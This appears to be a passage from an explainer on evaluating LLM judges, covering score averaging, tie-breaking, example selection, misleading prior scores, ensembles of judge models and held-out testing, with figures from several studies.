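Repetition reduces random error. In Lail and Markham's tests, averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's success rate across all subjects from 71.7 to 81.5 per cent. But they counted ties as failures, and averaging cut ties from 20.4 to 4.5 per cent. If every tie was between the best answer and one other answer, breaking ties at random would have raised the success rate to about 82 per cent without averaging and 84 per cent with it, so most of the gain may have come from breaking ties.

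In the same tests, showing the judge a poor answer with its score raised the success rate to 73.8 per cent with single scores, but made almost no difference when the judge's scores were averaged (81.7 per cent). With averaging, a one-sentence criterion still raised the rate to 83.6 per cent, and the criterion and example together gave 82.6 per cent. The example's score came from a model, not an expert. The same example also preceded all four answers, so the test could not detect a shift that affected their scores equally, because the winner would not have changed.

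Varied examples do not always improve a judge's accuracy. When Chu and colleagues chose examples that differed from one another as much as possible, accuracy was 73 per cent on the physics answers, against 75 per cent with random examples, and 62 per cent on chemistry, against 69 per cent with the experts' own examples. Examples of similar answers with different grades worked much better. But the test answers came from the same sets as the examples, so the experiment could not show whether variety helps a judge grade unfamiliar work, as it helped the model trained on all of DROP.

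Telling a judge to ignore a misleading score doesn't work reliably. When Kapetanovic and colleagues added such a warning, GPT-4.1 lost no accuracy on the messaging data, where it had lost almost eight points without one. But on the relativity summary, the score fell about as much with the warning as without it, and asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop from 0.43 to 0.63 points. Leaving out the earlier score is safer, but an expert who relies on graded examples has to include their scores.

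Adding more judges helps only if their mistakes differ. On a second dataset, Mukherjee and colleagues compared the average scores of up to five models with a human rater's scores, using two other people's scores as the reference. Averaging two models was enough to beat the human rater at judging whether answers met the task's checkable requirements. But even five models fell short at judging the quality of the language, and the trend suggested that adding more models like them would never close the gap.

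Testing on held-out work, which plays no part in choosing the examples or wording, can reveal overfitting. Lail and Markham tuned a formula that blended scores from a large and a small model. It reached 83.2 per cent on the data used for tuning but 80.2 per cent on the held-out questions, where its apparent advantage disappeared and it fell slightly below the large model's plain average. With about 340 held-out questions, the drop could be partly due to chance.

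The held-out work also has to differ from the examples in the ways that future work will. A random fifth of the physician's drafts would probably resemble the rest. She would learn more by also grading replies from another service, replies in an unfamiliar style, and replies that are well written but unsafe, then checking the judge's signed error on each group.
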